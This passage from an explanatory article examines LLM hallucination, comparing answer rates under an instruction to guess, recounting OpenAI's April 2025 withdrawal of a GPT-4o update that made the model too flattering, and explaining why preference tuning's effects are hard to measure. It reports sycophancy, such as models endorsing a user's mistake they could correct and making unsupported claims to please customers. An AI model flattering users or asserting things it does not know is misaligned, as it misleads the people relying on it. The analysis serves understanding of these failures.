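When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 more correct ones. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers had been right, so it had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer. When both models guessed, they had nearly the same accuracy and error rate. The large difference in hallucination between them therefore came almost entirely from a difference in willingness to answer rather than in knowledge.

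The instruction to guess also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, which cut GPT-5's lead over it from 12 points to 4. Without the instruction, Claude had declined a third of the questions, which counted against it in a ranking by accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update

Users' approval visibly changed one released model for the worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which many people used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the new version early seemed to like it.

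The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model invent facts. A model can praise a bad business plan or encourage a rash decision without making a false statement that a test like SimpleQA would catch. When it endorses a falsehood, it may well be able to give the correct answer, as the assistants were when they accepted a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. OpenAI did not publish factual error rates for GPT-4o before and after the update, so we don't know whether the model also invented more facts. An increase is plausible, because training for customers' immediate satisfaction led to more unsupported claims in the simulated shop.

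### Too many changes at once

To measure the effect of preference tuning on a commercial model, we would need to compare it with the same model without that tuning. Developers rarely release the base versions of their leading models. They also combine supervised examples, human preferences and automatically checked rewards without publishing the proportions. The models in these comparisons have all been tuned as assistants, yet their hallucination rates on two versions of one benchmark range from 4% to 92%. So tuning a model as an assistant doesn't by itself determine how often it invents an answer. The details of the tuning may matter a great deal, but so may other differences between the models.

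Successive models from one company are not much easier to compare. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and any of these could affect how often it guesses. Newer models may also be larger or have seen more text about obscure subjects, which would reduce errors without any change in tuning. The figures for older models can also change, because OpenAI sometimes retests them using later versions than the ones it first released.

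Search tools could also reduce false statements in a company's product without making the model itself less likely to guess, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't have to remember it. AA-Omniscience avoids this problem by forbidding tools, but users of a chatbot with web search may seldom face the situation it tests.

Developers could settle much of this by testing the base model and each later checkpoint on the same questions, with the same prompt and no tools, and publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. Tülu 3's public checkpoints made this comparison possible for an 8-billion-parameter model. No comparable series of checkpoints is available for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.
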